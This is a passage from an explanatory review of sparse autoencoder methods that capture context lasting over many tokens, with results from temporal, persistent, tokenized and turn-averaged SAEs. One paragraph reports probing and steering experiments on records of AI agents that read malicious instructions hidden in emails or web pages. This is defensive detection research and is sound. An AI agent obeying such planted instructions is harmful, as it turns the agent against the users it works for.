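An attention layer computes the predictable code p[t] by comparing x[t] with the earlier vectors and taking a weighted mixture of their codes. An ordinary SAE then computes the novel code n[t] from what is left over. Only n[t] has to be sparse, so a feature that continues from earlier tokens no longer counts toward the sparsity limit. In a Spanish story about a dog, the predictable code should mostly capture the language and the subject, and the novel code should mostly capture the identity of each new word.

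To see what each code captures, the researchers split the activations into a part that changes slowly along the text and a part that changes quickly. They then measured how closely each code's pattern of similarities between tokens matched the pattern in each part, with 1 meaning identical patterns.

| Code | Match with the slow part | Match with the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
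| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Standard SAEs capture some of the slowly changing information, but more of the quickly changing information. The new method had about the same total reconstruction error as standard SAEs.

In another test, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with clear breaks between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike when both tokens belonged to the same event. The standard SAE codes of different tokens were generally not very similar, and grouping tokens by these codes mostly put instances of the same word together.

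One experiment tested whether the model uses the information in the codes, which their similarity alone does not prove. The model was given sequences of words that traced a random path over a 3×3 grid, with one word per square. A model that has learned the grid will predict a word from a neighbouring square next. The researchers replaced the code at the last token with the code for another square. This moved the prediction to that square's neighbours for four of the nine squares with the predictable code, and for none with standard SAE codes.

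However, the predictable code is harder to read than an SAE's. It uses about 2,000 dictionary entries, although it varies along only 20 to 30 directions. It can show that two tokens belong to the same event, but it doesn't give a short list of features that describe the event. The method also worked less well late in the network. At layer 26 of Llama's 32, the predictable part no longer made up most of the code, perhaps because the model is discarding context that doesn't help predict the next token. Standard SAEs may suit such layers better.

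### Rewarding smoothness

Temporal SAEs keep the usual encoder and change only the training. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the entries for high-level features. These entries have to rebuild as much of each vector as they can on their own, and the remaining 80% fill in the rest. An extra term in the loss applies only to the high-level entries. For text i in a batch of N, it is

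−log( exp(s(z_i[t], z_i[t−1])) / sum over j of exp(s(z_i[t], z_j[t−1])) )

where s is cosine similarity. The term is small when the code at token t resembles the code at the previous token of the same text more than it resembles codes from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could satisfy the smoothness requirement by giving every token the same code.

With this extra term, the codes were better for identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. They were about as good as before for identifying parts of speech, and the reconstruction was only slightly worse. The term can favour context more strongly by comparing each token with a random one from the previous 25 instead of its direct neighbour. In Pythia-160M, this change raised accuracy on the source question by 0.11 but lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10.

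Smoothness can also mislead. Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts and found that some high-level entries stayed active after the subject changed. They suggest the model itself may retain the earlier context. But the training term also rewards entries for staying active, so we can't tell from the entries alone which explanation is right.

The separation between the two groups may also be fragile. The researchers scored how sharply entries change from token to token, with lower scores meaning smoother changes. In layer 8 of Pythia-160M, they measured 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the others. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs for the same layer and found the reverse order, 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the others. In Gemma 2 2B, both teams measured 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the others.

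### Giving each feature a memory

Persistent SAEs let training decide how long each feature should last. The encoder computes a sparse activation a_j[t] for entry j from the current vector, as usual, but the decoder rebuilds the vector from a running state:

state_j[t] = r_j × state_j[t−1] + (1 − r_j) × a_j[t]

The persistence r_j is a learned number between 0 and 0.999, and only the activations have to be sparse. After a feature's activation becomes zero, its state halves at every token if r_j = 0.5, but takes 69 tokens to halve if r_j = 0.99. A feature can therefore activate at only a few tokens and still contribute to the reconstruction for a whole passage, as the row-by-row argument implies it should.

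The factor 1 − r_j makes slow entries respond weakly to a single clue. At r_j = 0.99, one activation of strength 1 raises the state by only 0.01. Such an entry is better suited to a topic that many words confirm than to a sarcastic remark that depends on one word, unless that word activates the entry very strongly.

Luo and colleagues found that most entries learned short memories and a few learned long ones. In Gemma 2 2B, their SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. Slower entries activated more often at punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones at nouns. This fits the evidence that some models collect information about a clause at its comma or full stop. Explanations written by a language model scored 0.79 at predicting the activations of the slowest 1% of entries, compared with 0.89 for the fastest half.

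The slow entries were still informative as a group. On text that switched between exam subjects, a probe on only the slowest entries identified the current subject nearly as well as one on entries that the researchers had selected using the subject labels.

Another test used records of AI agents that had read a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. The researchers passed the records through Gemma 2 2B and trained probes at the end of the suspicious text. Probes on fast entries and standard SAE codes worked best at that point, but their performance fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens. The performance of probes on slow entries fell less.

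This does not by itself show that Gemma stores the warning at those later tokens, because the SAE's own state would keep some of the signal even if every later vector had lost it. The researchers think both the state and the later vectors contribute, since those vectors may also activate the same slow entries again. To test whether these entries' directions influence Gemma, they asked it whether an injection had occurred and pushed its activations along them. This shifted the answer more than pushing along standard SAE directions did. The test shows that Gemma responds to these directions when someone adds them, but not how much of the signal Gemma was carrying itself.

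### Taking word identity out of the dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy leaves more of the dictionary free for context. Their tokenized SAE adds a lookup table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary:

reconstruction[t] = D z[t] + b + lookup(token t)

Here b is a constant vector, which most SAEs also have. The table supplies what "York" contributes in any context, so the entries only need to represent what the context adds. On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active entries. Fewer than 5% of the entries responded to any single token on its own, compared with 76% in the older SAEs.

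The researchers also rated 20 entries per SAE without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 when they added the table to a TopK SAE, though the sample was small. The table covers only the current token, so pairs such as "New York" still need dictionary entries.

These methods differ in how often a feature that is true of 500 tokens draws on the sparsity budget:

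| Method | What the encoder reads | When the feature uses the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | one vector | at every token where it is active |
| Tokenized SAE | one vector | at every token, but with less competition from word identity |
| Temporal SAE | one vector | at every token, with a reward for staying on |
| Persistent SAE | one vector | when the fading state needs renewing |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | one vector and all earlier ones | when earlier tokens do not predict it |
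| Turn-averaged SAE | the average of a whole turn | once per turn |

Multi-token transcoders also take a whole text as input, but they model how one layer moves features between positions, whereas these methods describe the vectors themselves.

### One code for a whole turn

A turn is one message in a conversation, from either the user or the assistant. Der and colleagues average the residual stream over all the tokens of a turn and train an SAE on the result:

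x̄ = (x[1] + … + x[T]) / T

loss = |x̄ − decode(encode(x̄))|²

The average has as many channels as a single vector, so the SAE needs no changes. The researchers used layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, about 70% of the way through the network, where each vector has 3,584 channels. They trained the SAE on assistant turns from a million real conversations with chatbots. Its dictionary had 32,768 entries, with 128 active on average. One pass through the data covered about 1.58 million turns, compared with 266 million tokens for a standard SAE. For an average turn of about 168 tokens, a standard SAE with the same settings produces more than 21,000 active strengths, while the turn-averaged SAE produces 128.

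Averaging favours features that last. If a feature has strength 1 at all 168 tokens, its strength in the average is also 1. If a word feature has strength 5 at one token and zero elsewhere, its strength in the average is about 0.03. An SAE trained on the average therefore reduces its error very little by using a dictionary entry for the word, and it no longer has to use one of its few active entries on the lasting feature at every token.

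The researchers divided the squared reconstruction error by the squared length of the input, so an SAE that always returned a vector of zeros would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Standard, per token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE does worse on single tokens than returning zeros would. The standard SAE also does poorly on averages, which look unlike any of the vectors it trained on.

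The other two designs try to handle both. The decoupled version trains one SAE on the average and another on each token's difference from it. The nested version is a single SAE with two training goals. The first half of its entries must rebuild the average, and all the entries together must rebuild each token:

loss = (error on single tokens) + (error on the average, using only the first half)

It comes close to the specialised SAE on both tasks.

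### A wrong answer about the digit 9

Der and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reply that gives the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 as 95, when the right answer is 88. The active turn-averaged entries included one for incorrect answers to puzzles about excluded digits and one for confident false statements about numbers. For the standard SAE, the researchers added up each entry's activations over the turn and took the 128 entries with the highest totals. These included entries for digits and number systems, but none for being wrong. The nested SAE did have entries for errors.

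Being wrong is a property of the whole sentence, so the row-by-row argument implies that a standard SAE will represent it poorly. The example isn't conclusive, however, because an entry that seems to respond to wrong answers to digit puzzles might respond to any digit puzzle. Models often get these puzzles wrong, so it is hard to tell which is true from the texts where the entry is most active. Running the same sentence with 88 in place of 95 would help. The researchers also chose their examples by hand to show a contrast.

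The same SAE could describe texts much longer than the turns it was trained on. For a computer graphics paper of about 30,000 tokens, its list included graphics, video games, programming and academic writing, while the standard SAE's list had no entry for graphics. The paper was one of two documents that the researchers selected from about 50.

### Two tests with opposite winners

Der and colleagues then compared the methods on 2,000 turns not in the training data. For each standard or nested SAE, they made one list of features per turn, ranked by either the sum or the maximum of each feature's activations over the tokens.

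In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a list of feature descriptions and had to pick the matching text out of ten. For the second, Claude first summarised each turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and certainty. Sonnet then saw the summary with two feature lists and chose the list that described the turn more completely. The second column gives each method's average win rate against the other four.

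| Feature list | Right text out of ten | Coverage comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Standard SAE, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged SAE | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Nested SAE, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested SAE, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% |

The two tests measure different things. A single rare word can be enough to pick a text out of ten, and taking the maximum puts such words at the top of the list. A description of tone or purpose applies to many texts, so it helps less with identification but fills more of the 24 fields.

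The 87.9% also includes comparisons with the nested SAE's lists, which were easier to beat. Against the standard SAE with maximum, the turn-averaged SAE won 79.7% of the time. The nested SAE did poorly partly because of how the researchers built its lists. About 99% of its top 128 entries came from the half of its dictionary trained on averages, so the other half contributed almost nothing to the comparison.

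The coverage result depends heavily on the judgement of language models, which wrote the feature descriptions and the summaries and chose the winners. The summary instructions also told the model not to quote or paraphrase the text, which favours general features over specific ones. Claude based its descriptions of turn-averaged entries on whole turns, but its descriptions of standard entries on individual highlighted tokens.

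The judge's choices depended on its setup. When the researchers supplied the opening of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, the turn-averaged SAE won only 49.1% of comparisons, about what random choices would give. It won between 62.7% and 83.1% in three other setups, two of which used the smaller model Haiku.

A further test replaced the judge with a text-embedding model, whose vectors were used to measure the similarity between the feature descriptions and the summary fields. The turn-averaged SAE again scored highest, at 0.663, compared with 0.647 for the standard SAE with sums and 0.617 with maxima. The result is therefore less likely to be due only to the judge, but language models still wrote the descriptions and summaries.

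### What the average discards

The mean gives every token equal weight, but language models often gather information at particular tokens, such as a full stop or the last token of a name. In a long turn, averaging dilutes a feature stored at one such token almost to nothing. A turn-averaged SAE may therefore miss a span feature when the model has summarised the span at one position. Der and colleagues leave this effect to future work. Averaging probe scores also dilutes short signals.

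The average also loses the order of the tokens and the position of each feature. An entry for false statements shows that the turn contains one, but not which sentence is false or which token the model would read this from. At layer 0, in a model without position signals in its input vectors, "New York" and "York New" have the same average. In later layers the averages can differ, but only because attention and the MLPs have already combined the words at individual positions.

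Working with whole turns makes it easier to trace influences through a long conversation. Attribution graphs estimate how much each active feature affects later ones. With single-token features, they need a node for every active feature at every token. For ten turns totaling 250 tokens, that is about 128,000 nodes over four layers, compared with about 5,000 for turn-averaged features. In tests that changed the activations, the estimates for all three kinds of SAE agreed substantially with the measured effects, but those for the turn-averaged SAE agreed least.

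In these graphs, the nested SAE accounted for the model's computation most completely, followed by the standard SAE and then the turn-averaged one. The nested SAE can also be applied to single tokens, so it can show where in the turn an entry trained on averages is active.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) replaces turns with chunks of varying length. Its SAEs compute one code from a chunk's average vector and are trained to rebuild that average, predict the next chunk's average, or both. The model processes the two chunks separately, with no attention between them, so the first chunk's code can predict the second only through what the chunks have in common, such as their language or subject. Training on this prediction therefore directly rewards codes that represent span features.
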